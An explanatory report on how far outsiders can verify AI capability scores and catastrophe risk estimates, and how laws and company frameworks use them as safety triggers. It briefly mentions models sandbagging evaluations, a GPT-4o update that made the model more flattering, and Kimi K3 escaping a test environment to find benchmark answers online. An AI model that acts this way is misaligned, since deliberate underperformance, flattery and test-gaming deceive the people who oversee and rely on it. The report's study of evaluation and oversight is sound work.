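# Can outsiders check AI capability scores and catastrophe risk estimates, and should that decide which one triggers safety obligations?

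## What are capability scores and catastrophe risk estimates?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Many of these companies have promised stronger safeguards for models that become dangerous enough, and some governments have written similar duties into law. Each promise or duty needs a trigger, which could be a capability score or a catastrophe risk estimate. A capability score is the result of a test of what a model can do. A catastrophe risk estimate is a judgement of how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster and how much harm the disaster would do.

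Suppose a developer gives its AI model 100 hacking tasks, each a small computer system with a hidden flaw, and the model breaks into 46 of them. The developer also estimates that releasing the model would add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. The capability score of 46 is a count of test results, while the risk estimate is a forecast of events that depend on criminals, network defenders and governments as well as on the model.

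### From a test to a score

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do in some area, and the score is the number it yields, here 46%. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on a philosophical account in which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried", and separates competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it). The developer wants to know the model's competence, but a test records only performance. The invented model may have failed some tasks it could solve, because the prompt was unclear, it lacked a tool for running code, or its safety training made it refuse. It may also have been sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose.

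Testers try to narrow that gap through elicitation, which covers the prompts they write, the tools and extra training they give the model, and the number of attempts they allow. A model that solves 46 tasks with one attempt at each might solve 60 with ten, so a score means little without a description of the elicitation behind it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, surveys testing practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments*. It advises testers to base their effort on what a realistic adversary would invest and which techniques that adversary could get hold of. Because a determined attacker may get round a model's refusals, some developers keep versions with weakened refusals purely for testing. The Forum also advises leaving a margin, because users often discover better techniques in the months after a release.

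Other evaluations measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of success at a harmful task that comes from using the model. Researchers give one group of novices the model and a second group only ordinary online resources. If 30% of the people with the model succeed and 12% of the others do, the uplift is 18 percentage points. The Forum considers these simulations expensive but the most realistic evidence available. It also points out that they are biased because the experimenters give participants a clear goal, materials and a laboratory, all of which a real attacker would have to find alone.

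### From a score to a risk estimate

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. The invented developer's estimate of 1 in 10,000 is therefore incomplete until someone says what counts as catastrophic. One available threshold, from the British government's National Risk Register, is more than 1,000 deaths or economic damage in the tens of billions of pounds. The Frontier Model Forum cites the register in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025).

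Getting from test results to such a number takes information that no test of the model contains. The Frontier Model Forum describes one approach, which combines measured uplift with the number of people who might attempt the harm, their likelihood of trying, and their odds of success in real conditions. With made-up inputs the arithmetic is short. Suppose that 200 groups have the means to attempt a catastrophic cyberattack, that each has a 1% chance of trying in a given year, and that the model raises an attempt's chance of success by 5 in 100,000. Then

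200 × 0.01 × 0.00005 = 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000 a year. If each group instead has a 10% chance of trying, the estimate rises to 1 in 1,000 while the score stays at 46. The Forum reports no consensus on how to do this extrapolation. Most risk estimates for advanced AI are in fact verbal ("low", "moderate"), and the Frontier Model Forum notes that the numerical ones often rest on consultation with experts, where a nuclear engineer could draw on records of component failures.

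*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes inherent risk, which is the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, which is the level after them, and both from marginal risk, which is the difference a model makes compared with a chosen baseline. Two developers who both publish "1 in 10,000" may therefore mean different things. The developer's invented estimate is marginal because it covers only "added" risk. If competing models already give attackers the same help, one more such model adds almost nothing, and its developer can truthfully report a tiny number. Many tiny increases can still add up to a large one, which the Forum calls "risk creep".

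### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A trigger is the condition that brings a safety obligation into force. Developers usually set out their triggers in a safety framework, a published policy that states which safeguards the company must apply if a model crosses a given threshold. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold by the quantity each one limits.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, classes general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk" when their training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Developers can forecast this figure before training begins. But it is only an indirect measure of potential harm, since two models with the same training budget can differ in what they can do. Koessler and colleagues would use it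 only as a first filter to identify models that need a closer look.

A capability threshold is a stated level of capability above which the developer must add safeguards. For the invented model, the threshold might be solving half of the 100 hacking tasks, so its score of 46 would fall just short. Real frameworks more often state the level in words, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy weapons of mass destruction. Somebody then has to judge which scores amount to that ability, even when the scores are exact.

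A risk threshold is a limit on estimated risk. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries, which have used such thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. The invented developer's figure equals the upper British limit, but the two are not comparable because the developer's estimate is for an event that could kill more than a thousand people, not for the death of one member of the public.

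The choice of threshold can change the outcome for a single model. With a capability threshold of 50 tasks and a risk threshold of 1 in 100,000 a year, the invented model stays under the first limit and exceeds the second by a factor of ten. Koessler and colleagues would, for now, use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. Their method is to choose an acceptable level of risk, model the routes from capability to harm, and find the capability at which the risk would become too high. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) attempts this for misuse. It proposes a minimum threshold for hacking, with large quantitative uncertainties, but for biological weapons it still lacks expert estimates of the uplift at each stage of an attack. A capability threshold derived this way depends on a risk estimate, even though the finished rule mentions only a score.

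### Five things an outsider might check

The question "Can outsiders check this number?" includes at least five separate questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others.

An outsider cannot tell from a model's public name whether the tested model is the deployed one. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out that the name refers to a service with many parts (the trained model, hidden instructions, filters, settings, hardware), and that the provider can change any of them without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o markedly more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within four days, but the name stayed the same. Ristea and Mavroudis also collected 69,600 observations of the configuration labels that OpenAI attaches to its models' answers, covering six model names over two months. No name kept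 a configuration stable enough for an outsider to be sure of testing the same system, not even the dated versions, which customers choose because they should not change. A new label does not prove that any dangerous ability changed. The model may also differ between hosting companies. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier audit of services offering Meta's openly available Llama models, which found that a third of the services deviated from the reference version.

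Reproducing a score means running the same test on the same model again and getting the same result within sampling error, the variation that chance alone produces. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) lists the materials needed: the prompts, the code, the scoring rules, the data or a substitute for it, an identifier for the exact version of the model, and instructions good enough to follow.

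Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with an independently designed test or analysis. For example, an outsider could write a new set of hacking tasks and see whether the invented model again looks like a middling hacker. These terms aren't used consistently, so it helps to ask what a developer means by "reproducible". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) uses the word to mean repeating the same analysis on the same data, which doesn't require running the model again.

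Validity is how well a score measures the capability it is supposed to measure. Hacking evaluations commonly use "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find text hidden in a vulnerable system. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that these exercises cover limited aspects of real attacks and that developers often do too little to assess the validity of their tests.

Finally, outsiders can compare a prediction with what happens. A capability score becomes a prediction only when someone adds a claim about the world, for instance that models scoring above 40 will lead to more break-ins. A risk estimate is already a prediction, but it takes a long time to check if the event is rare. If the 1 in 10,000 estimate is correct and such attacks have no other source, the probability of a year without a catastrophe is 99.99%. If the true risk is a hundred times higher, that probability is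 still 99%.

All five checks have some counterpart for each number, though the work involved differs.

| Check | 46 of 100 hacking tasks | 1 in 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Same model? | Compare the tested system with the one customers use | Do the same, and compare the assumed safeguards and users with the real ones |
| Reproduce | Rerun the same tasks with the same elicitation | Redo the calculation from the developer's inputs, or question the same experts again |
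| Replicate | Write new tasks and see whether the conclusion holds | Have a second team build its own risk model |
| Validity | See whether success on the tasks goes with success against real, defended networks | See whether the calculation covers the main routes to catastrophe and whether evidence supports each input |
| Match with events | Turn the score into a forecast and compare it with incident records | Wait for many years of data, or test forecasts of smaller events on the way to a catastrophe |

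These checks can't show whether a threshold is in the right place. Vishwarupe and colleagues separate descriptive claims ("the model achieves X%") from normative ones ("the model is safe enough"). Both of the hypothetical developer's numbers are descriptive. Each becomes part of a normative claim when the developer cites it as a reason to release the model, and someone could accept the number without agreeing that it justifies release.

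### Who would check, and with what

A contracted auditor's access depends on the contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort such audits into four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system. They can query several versions of the model, read its written reasoning, switch off the filters that block harmful requests, and see a limited amount of internal information. At the next level, auditors spend at least several months reading internal safety documents and samples of training logs, interviewing staff, rerunning some of the company's own evaluations, and looking for statistical signatures that link the audited model to the deployed one. Audits at these two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The two higher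 levels aim to catch deception, but Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet feasible.

For METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave the non-profit AI evaluator non-public evidence, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Auditors check models on behalf of customers, investors and insurers, who want assurance but cannot inspect the models themselves. But the developer often pays for the audit and can influence its timing, scope and publication, so Brundage and colleagues want payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. Demand for audits is about to grow. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have agreed to hire an external auditor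 by 31 December 2026. The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing the audits.

A regulator's access depends on what the statute grants. It normally starts from documents that developers are legally required to produce. Under the EU's AI Act, as Ristea and Mavroudis summarise it, providers must document a model's architecture, training process and data governance, and those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess the risks. A statute can go further and let officials demand test logs or run their own tests. The regulator needs to check the numbers it receives because it must decide whether an obligation applies, and may have to defend that decision against a company that disagrees. It also has reason to distrust them. Koessler and colleagues warn that a risk threshold gives companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates, and a company just under a capability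 threshold has a similar incentive to put less effort into elicitation.

A rival laboratory normally has only public access, meaning the product any customer can buy and whatever reports the developer publishes. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments also rely on public information and public products. A rival has skilled testers, its own evaluations and similar models to compare with the competitor's, but it usually cannot remove the competitor's filters or see a model that the competitor uses only internally.

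A developer has an interest in checking its competitors' models, partly for commercial reasons and partly because its own safety obligations can depend on them. The Frontier Model Forum found that the 2025 versions of several safety frameworks let a developer reconsider its safeguards in light of what competitors do. OpenAI's version allowed an adjustment if another company had "verifiably released" a system of similar capability without comparable protections, provided that OpenAI announced the change, confirmed that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stayed more protective than the competitor. To use such a clause, a developer has to establish what a competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work, usually without the competitor's help.

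## Which quantities trigger obligations today?

Most laws and company policies on dangerous AI capabilities work in two stages. An entry condition determines which developers or models the duties cover, and a later test determines whether a particular model is safe enough to release or use. Legislators have mostly chosen entry conditions they can state as a number, such as training compute or yearly revenue. They have largely left the later test, where a capability score or risk estimate would matter, to the developer.

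### California and New York

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. The heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. If the invented developer from the hacking example had trained its model with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, SB 53 would not cover that model, even if it solved all 100 tasks instead of 46.

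SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Among other things, the framework must describe the thresholds the developer uses to judge "whether a frontier model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". The developer writes those thresholds, tests its own model against them and decides what safeguards follow. The law sets no score and no maximum probability. It defines a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It describes likelihood only as "foreseeable and material".

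When a large developer releases a new model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as one in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims.

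SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose a developer estimates a risk at 1 in 10,000, and that estimate is a hundred times too low. The developer has not broken this rule if it made the estimate in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it. An official would therefore examine how the developer arrived at its estimate, which is much easier to establish than the true risk.

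SB 53 mentions verifiability only in connection with which models and developers the law covers. From 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise each year on whether to update those definitions. It must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the determination is, and whether outside parties could verify it. The law sets no such criterion for the capability thresholds that developers write for themselves.

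New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same two numbers and also requires developers to publish a framework with thresholds they choose themselves. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the law, and large developers will pay the office's costs. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

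The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and a large developer's failure to comply with its own framework counts as a violation. To win a case over a capability threshold in that framework, the Attorney General would have to show that a model had crossed it. This would be fairly simple if the threshold were "50 of 100 tasks" and much harder if it were "significant help to novices", so a developer worried about lawsuits has a reason to prefer the second wording.

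### The European Union

The EU's legal criterion is capability, with compute as a proxy. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* of the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which evaluators should establish with suitable technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". Passing the 10<sup>25</sup> compute threshold only creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Compute therefore decides a model's status only when neither the provider nor the Commission brings evidence about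 its capabilities.

A compute threshold is a simple trigger, but it goes out of date quickly. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a code of practice under the Act. The independent experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but in July 2025 they warned that hundreds of models might pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold and to consider others based on capability. The Act's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still uses 10<sup>25</sup>.

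Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider must assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (general-purpose AI) offers a voluntary way to meet that duty and uses both quantities. Under Measure 3.4, signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, either as a percentage range or as a word such as "moderate". Under Measure 4.1, they must also define risk tiers, which help determine whether a risk is acceptable. For the risks that the code names, signatories must define these tiers by model capabilities and may add risk estimates. Signatories therefore have to estimate risk, but they don't have to use the estimate as a trigger.

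The tiers must also be "measurable", although Measure 4.1 does not require a numerical score. The provider applies the test itself, with a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation, and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that providers choose how much risk they will accept but must set the level in advance, which stops them from relaxing it just before a release. They can still change their frameworks if they record how and why.

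The European AI Office can check the result better than its American counterparts can. Before release, a signatory sends the Office a report with all relevant evaluation results and an account of the tasks, scoring and elicitation. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. For the risk estimates, the Office receives the results of the risk modelling, a justification and the assumptions about how people will use the model. An official can read the samples and judge whether the scoring was fair, but has no comparable way to check a probability.

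The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Using these powers requires staff, and the chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

### Company frameworks

Unlike the statutes, developers' own policies emphasize capability over compute. The stated trigger is nearly always a capability, usually described in words. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, has a threshold for models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold covers AI systems that a company or government relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage. This second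 threshold depends partly on how people use the system, so two copies of the same model could fall on different sides of it.

The policy's threshold for automated AI research looks more like a number. One way to meet it is to "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold. No single test yields that figure, so somebody has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without much help from AI, and then judge whether automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the difference between that rate and the actual one.

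In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI research threshold in the version of its policy then in force, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". The July policy suggests that earlier and "easier-to-measure" thresholds might be sensible. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main conclusions about likelihood in words, such as "very unlikely".

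Anthropic has made precise commitments before, but it could not reliably measure whether it was meeting all of them. Its first policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished one round three days late. Anyone with the two dates could have found that breach. The same policy called for a sixfold safety buffer between evaluations and the danger level, but Anthropic reported that its techniques could not confidently predict the buffer.

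Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow alone. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is under control. Anthropic would like third parties to decide which arguments are good enough, but for now it judges its own models. For the automated-research threshold, it plans a risk report reviewed by at least one disinterested outside expert. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve the reviewers.

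The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) gives the other three companies' frameworks as of November 2025: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025. Developers revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so all three may have changed since.

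Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reached the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with basic relevant training create known threats. For AI self-improvement, it reached the threshold if its impact was comparable to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. An internal advisory group reviewed the test results and made recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decided.

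Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels" relied more on risk. In its 2025 framework, a model reached the level for biological and similar weapons if it gave actors with low to medium resources enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is a risk estimate, so a second team could reproduce every test score and still disagree about whether the model had reached the level. Google DeepMind ran early-warning tests with its own alert levels, and its internal governance bodies reviewed the response.

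xAI was the exception, because its 2025 framework stated two limits as plain numbers. A model could answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to stay below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure to lie. Both numbers are comparatively easy to check. An outsider can run MASK, or send restricted queries to the public product and count the answers, though the result depends on which queries the tester picks.

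Neither number is a capability score. The answer rate measures how often the model's safeguards fail, so a model with expert knowledge of pathogens would pass if it refused reliably. A model that lied in 49% of MASK cases would also pass. Both limits were in xAI's framework as of November 2025, but a later version could have dropped them, so they may not bind xAI in December 2026.

### The White House accord and Amodei's outline

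Neither capability scores nor risk estimates trigger the main American federal commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary promises. The auditor pledge that Stan reported depends on a calendar deadline, and it does not bind developers that did not agree to it, however dangerous their models. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

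*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would use both capability and risk as triggers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that a developer with a much stronger model should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Applying that trigger means comparing capabilities, which requires an agreed measure of strength. OpenAI's leaders have suggested perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, as a measure for limits of their own. A second proposal would let the government block risky training, which requires judging the risk. Outside testers and evaluators stationed inside the laboratories would do much of the checking.

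Developers can also pause when no trigger requires it. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures can keep up. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has stated explicitly that the company may pause development even when the policy does not require it.

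| Instrument | Trigger quantity | Who measures | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, entry | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations; revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Developer | State authorities |
| SB 53, later test | Capability thresholds that the developer writes | Developer | State authorities, mainly from summaries |
| RAISE Act, entry (from January 2027) | The same compute and revenue figures | Developer | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
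| RAISE Act, later test | Capability thresholds that the developer writes | Developer | The new office; the Attorney General can sue |
| EU AI Act, entry | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Provider | European Commission, with its scientific panel |
| EU code of practice, later test | Capability tiers, with risk estimates as an optional addition | Provider | AI Office, with outside evaluators in many cases |
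| Anthropic's policy (July 2026) | Verbal capability and usage thresholds | Anthropic | Outside reviewers for some risk reports |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Verbal capability thresholds | OpenAI | Internal advisory group; outsiders when OpenAI invites them |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Verbal capability levels, some of which include expected harm | Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies |
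| xAI's framework (August 2025) | Answer rate below 1 in 20; MASK dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 | xAI | Anyone can run MASK or query the public product |
| White House accord | A company's agreement, with calendar deadlines | No measurement needed | External auditors whom the companies hire |
| Amodei's outline (proposal) | A large gain in capability; risk from planned training | Developers and outside testers | Evaluators inside laboratories; government |

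## How much of a dangerous capability score can an outsider reproduce?

An outsider can reproduce a score most easily when the test is public and anyone can download the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). But many dangerous capability scores come from private tests of closed models, and in those cases the outsider depends on what the developer or evaluator shares.

### What has to stay the same

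At least seven things affect a score: the model version, its safeguards, the prompts and tools, the number of attempts, the token budget, the task set and the grader. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and the token budget limits how much text the model can process in one attempt.

The model version includes the setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The leaderboard in BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* lists Claude Opus 5 at "High" effort and Kimi K3.1 Pro at "Max". Someone who reran either test at a lower setting could expect a different result.

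Safeguards affect capability scores because a refusal looks like a failure. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), two government testing bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, ran the American models with their safeguards switched off. The public versions have them switched on, so a customer who repeated the test would partly measure refusals.

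Prompts and tools are usually bundled in a "harness", the software that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model card in *Kimi K3*, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, names the harness behind each coding score. On one test Moonshot used its own harness, but it also reports the model's official leaderboard score of 67.3, which came from a different harness. The card also states how much randomness Moonshot allowed when the model chose its next word. The number of attempts and the token budget are just as easy to state. UK AISI, for example, specifies 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

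To reproduce a score, outsiders need to apply the same grading rules to awkward cases. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) notes that Moonshot gave a score of zero to competitors' runs that looked up the reference answers online. The rule is reasonable, but rerunning the test without it would give those competitors higher scores. Internet access also has to match. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) recalls that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online. Even the tester's apparent identity can matter a little, according to research described in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko).

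Moonshot's card covers ordinary benchmarks. Brundage and colleagues found that developers' published reports of outside safety assessments vary a lot, often omit details of the method, and sometimes don't name the evaluator. Developers explicitly withhold some material for security reasons, including how they think an attacker might use a model to build chemical or biological weapons. Test questions can be hazardous too, since a set of questions about growing a pathogen, with a marking key, is partly a manual. Testers also have reason to keep questions private, because future models might train on the answers. Developers could publish the number of attempts and the token budget without helping an attacker or exposing the answers.

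Two runs can differ even if all seven conditions match, because models normally choose each word partly at random. With that randomness switched off, small rounding differences between chips can still change a word, and one different command early in a hacking attempt can change the rest of the attempt.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose the invented model from the first section has a true success rate of 50% on hacking tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between one run's score and the true rate, is then

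√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05,

or 5 points on a test of 100 tasks. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 46 or lower about 24% of the time. The developer's score of 46 therefore can't establish that the model is below a threshold of 50. The 95% confidence interval around it, meaning the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result, runs from about 36 to 56. To narrow that to 4 points on either side, the developer would need about 600 tasks.

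A threshold rule has to deal with this overlap. It could apply the safeguards only when the score itself passes 50, or whenever the confidence interval includes 50. The same test result would leave the invented model exempt from the safeguards under the first version but subject to them under the second.

Scores from rerunning the same tasks usually vary less than the 5-point figure suggests. If the model solves half the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is 50%, but the standard error of a rerun is only 3 points. If it always solves the same 46 tasks and never solves the other 54, every rerun gives 46. If an outsider writes 100 new tasks, the standard error is the full 5 points, because the choice of tasks also adds random variation. A close match on a rerun may therefore show only that the model is consistent on those particular tasks.

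Chance also lets a developer pick a convenient result. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of passing each task, and the developer runs the whole test five times and publishes the lowest score. On average that score will be about 44. An auditor who reruns the test once and gets 50 has no grounds for suspicion, because two honest runs differ by six points or more over 40% of the time. To detect the selection, the auditor would need the logs of all five runs. Brundage and colleagues say their second level of audit can detect cherry-picked results, and auditors at that level see samples of testing logs.

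Repeated attempts can change a score far more than sampling error does. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 20 independent attempts is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64,

or 64%. But an outsider can't convert a published one-attempt average into a 20-attempt score with this formula. An average of 5% could mean that the model has a 5% chance on every task, in which case 20 attempts would raise the score to about 64%. It could also mean that the model always solves 5 tasks in 100 and never solves the rest, in which case 20 attempts would leave the score at 5%. Only the results for each task can settle which it is.

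The right number of attempts depends on the threat. A hacker can often see when a break-in has worked and can keep trying until then, so the 20-attempt score is informative. A novice who gets 20 different answers about how to grow a virus may not know which one is correct, so a score based on the best of the 20 could overstate how much the model helps.

### What government testers have checked

UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot launched the model and shortly before its weights were due. They used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The tester gives the model a known flaw, and the model must turn it into a working attack. K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The score evidently includes credit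 for partial progress, because K3 never reached the final stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, gives the average score of the top American models as 76.2% and notes that the models were not named. An outsider with enough hardware can now reproduce Kimi K3's score of 32%, since both the test and the weights are public. Outsiders can't reproduce the American average, because they would need to know which models were tested and have access to versions without safeguards.

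Sampling error is too small to change the main finding. If the 41 tasks are independent, the standard error of K3's score is at most about 7 points, and the gap to the American average is 44. K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is much less certain on ExploitBench alone. All 41 flaws are in the same piece of software, so a model that is unusually good or bad at exploiting that software would get a misleading score however often someone reran the test.

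The second part of the assessment used a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step route to the goal, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack once. If K3's true success rate is 10%, an identical set of ten attempts would produce no complete attack 35% of the time. One success in ten is compatible with any true rate from under 1% to about 45%. If a law applied to any model that "can complete this attack without human help", K3 could meet that test in one laboratory and not in another, even if neither made a mistake. The average number of steps would be a steadier measure because it draws on all ten attempts.

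UK AISI and CAISI also place models on a combined scale of hacking ability, where an extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. K3's position comes from ExploitBench alone, because Moonshot's hosting limited which tests the institutes could run. Other models' positions come from more tasks in more areas of hacking. Some of the institutes' benchmarks are private, so an outsider who reruns ExploitBench can check an input to the scale but can't recompute the scale.

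Other outside evidence is replication, because it comes from different tests that point the same way. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on its 70 tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. CAISI used its own evaluations in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and also found the model's hacking ability level with that of Opus 4.6. The agreement between the two institutes is informative, but they work together closely enough that they could share a blind spot. Irregular, a private testing company, also found K3 clearly better than GLM-5.2 in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, but K3 had no verified successes on Irregular's hardest set of tasks.

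CAISI had tested Chinese models before, starting with DeepSeek V3.1 and then Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. It found the Moonshot model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's, especially in hacking and mathematics. The weights of such models are public, so anyone, including their developers, can challenge the American government's findings by running their own tests.

Test results for closed models are harder for outsiders to reproduce. According to Brundage and colleagues, UK AISI and CAISI have tested some of these models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The fixes mean that the released model differs from the one the institutes tested. An outsider who later tests the public version and gets a different result can't tell whether the cause is the fix, the safeguards or the test.

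Published exact reruns of a developer's own dangerous capability test are hard to find. Brundage and colleagues expected their second level of audit, which includes such reruns, to become practical in early to mid-2026. In September 2026, Krywko reported that the field still had no standard for a rigorous audit.

### Can anyone check Moonshot's hacking score?

Moonshot's next model is a good test of how much open weights help outsiders reproduce a score. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced it in October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November. The weights are now public. Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the training data so that the open release would not extend what freely available models can do. To measure the effect of the removal, it compared the released model with a version trained on the full data.

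Maier describes how two versions of the model scored on an in-house test that Moonshot built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. In each task, the model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to gain the ability to run arbitrary code. The version trained on the full data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. Constantin reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3% on the same test and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7%.

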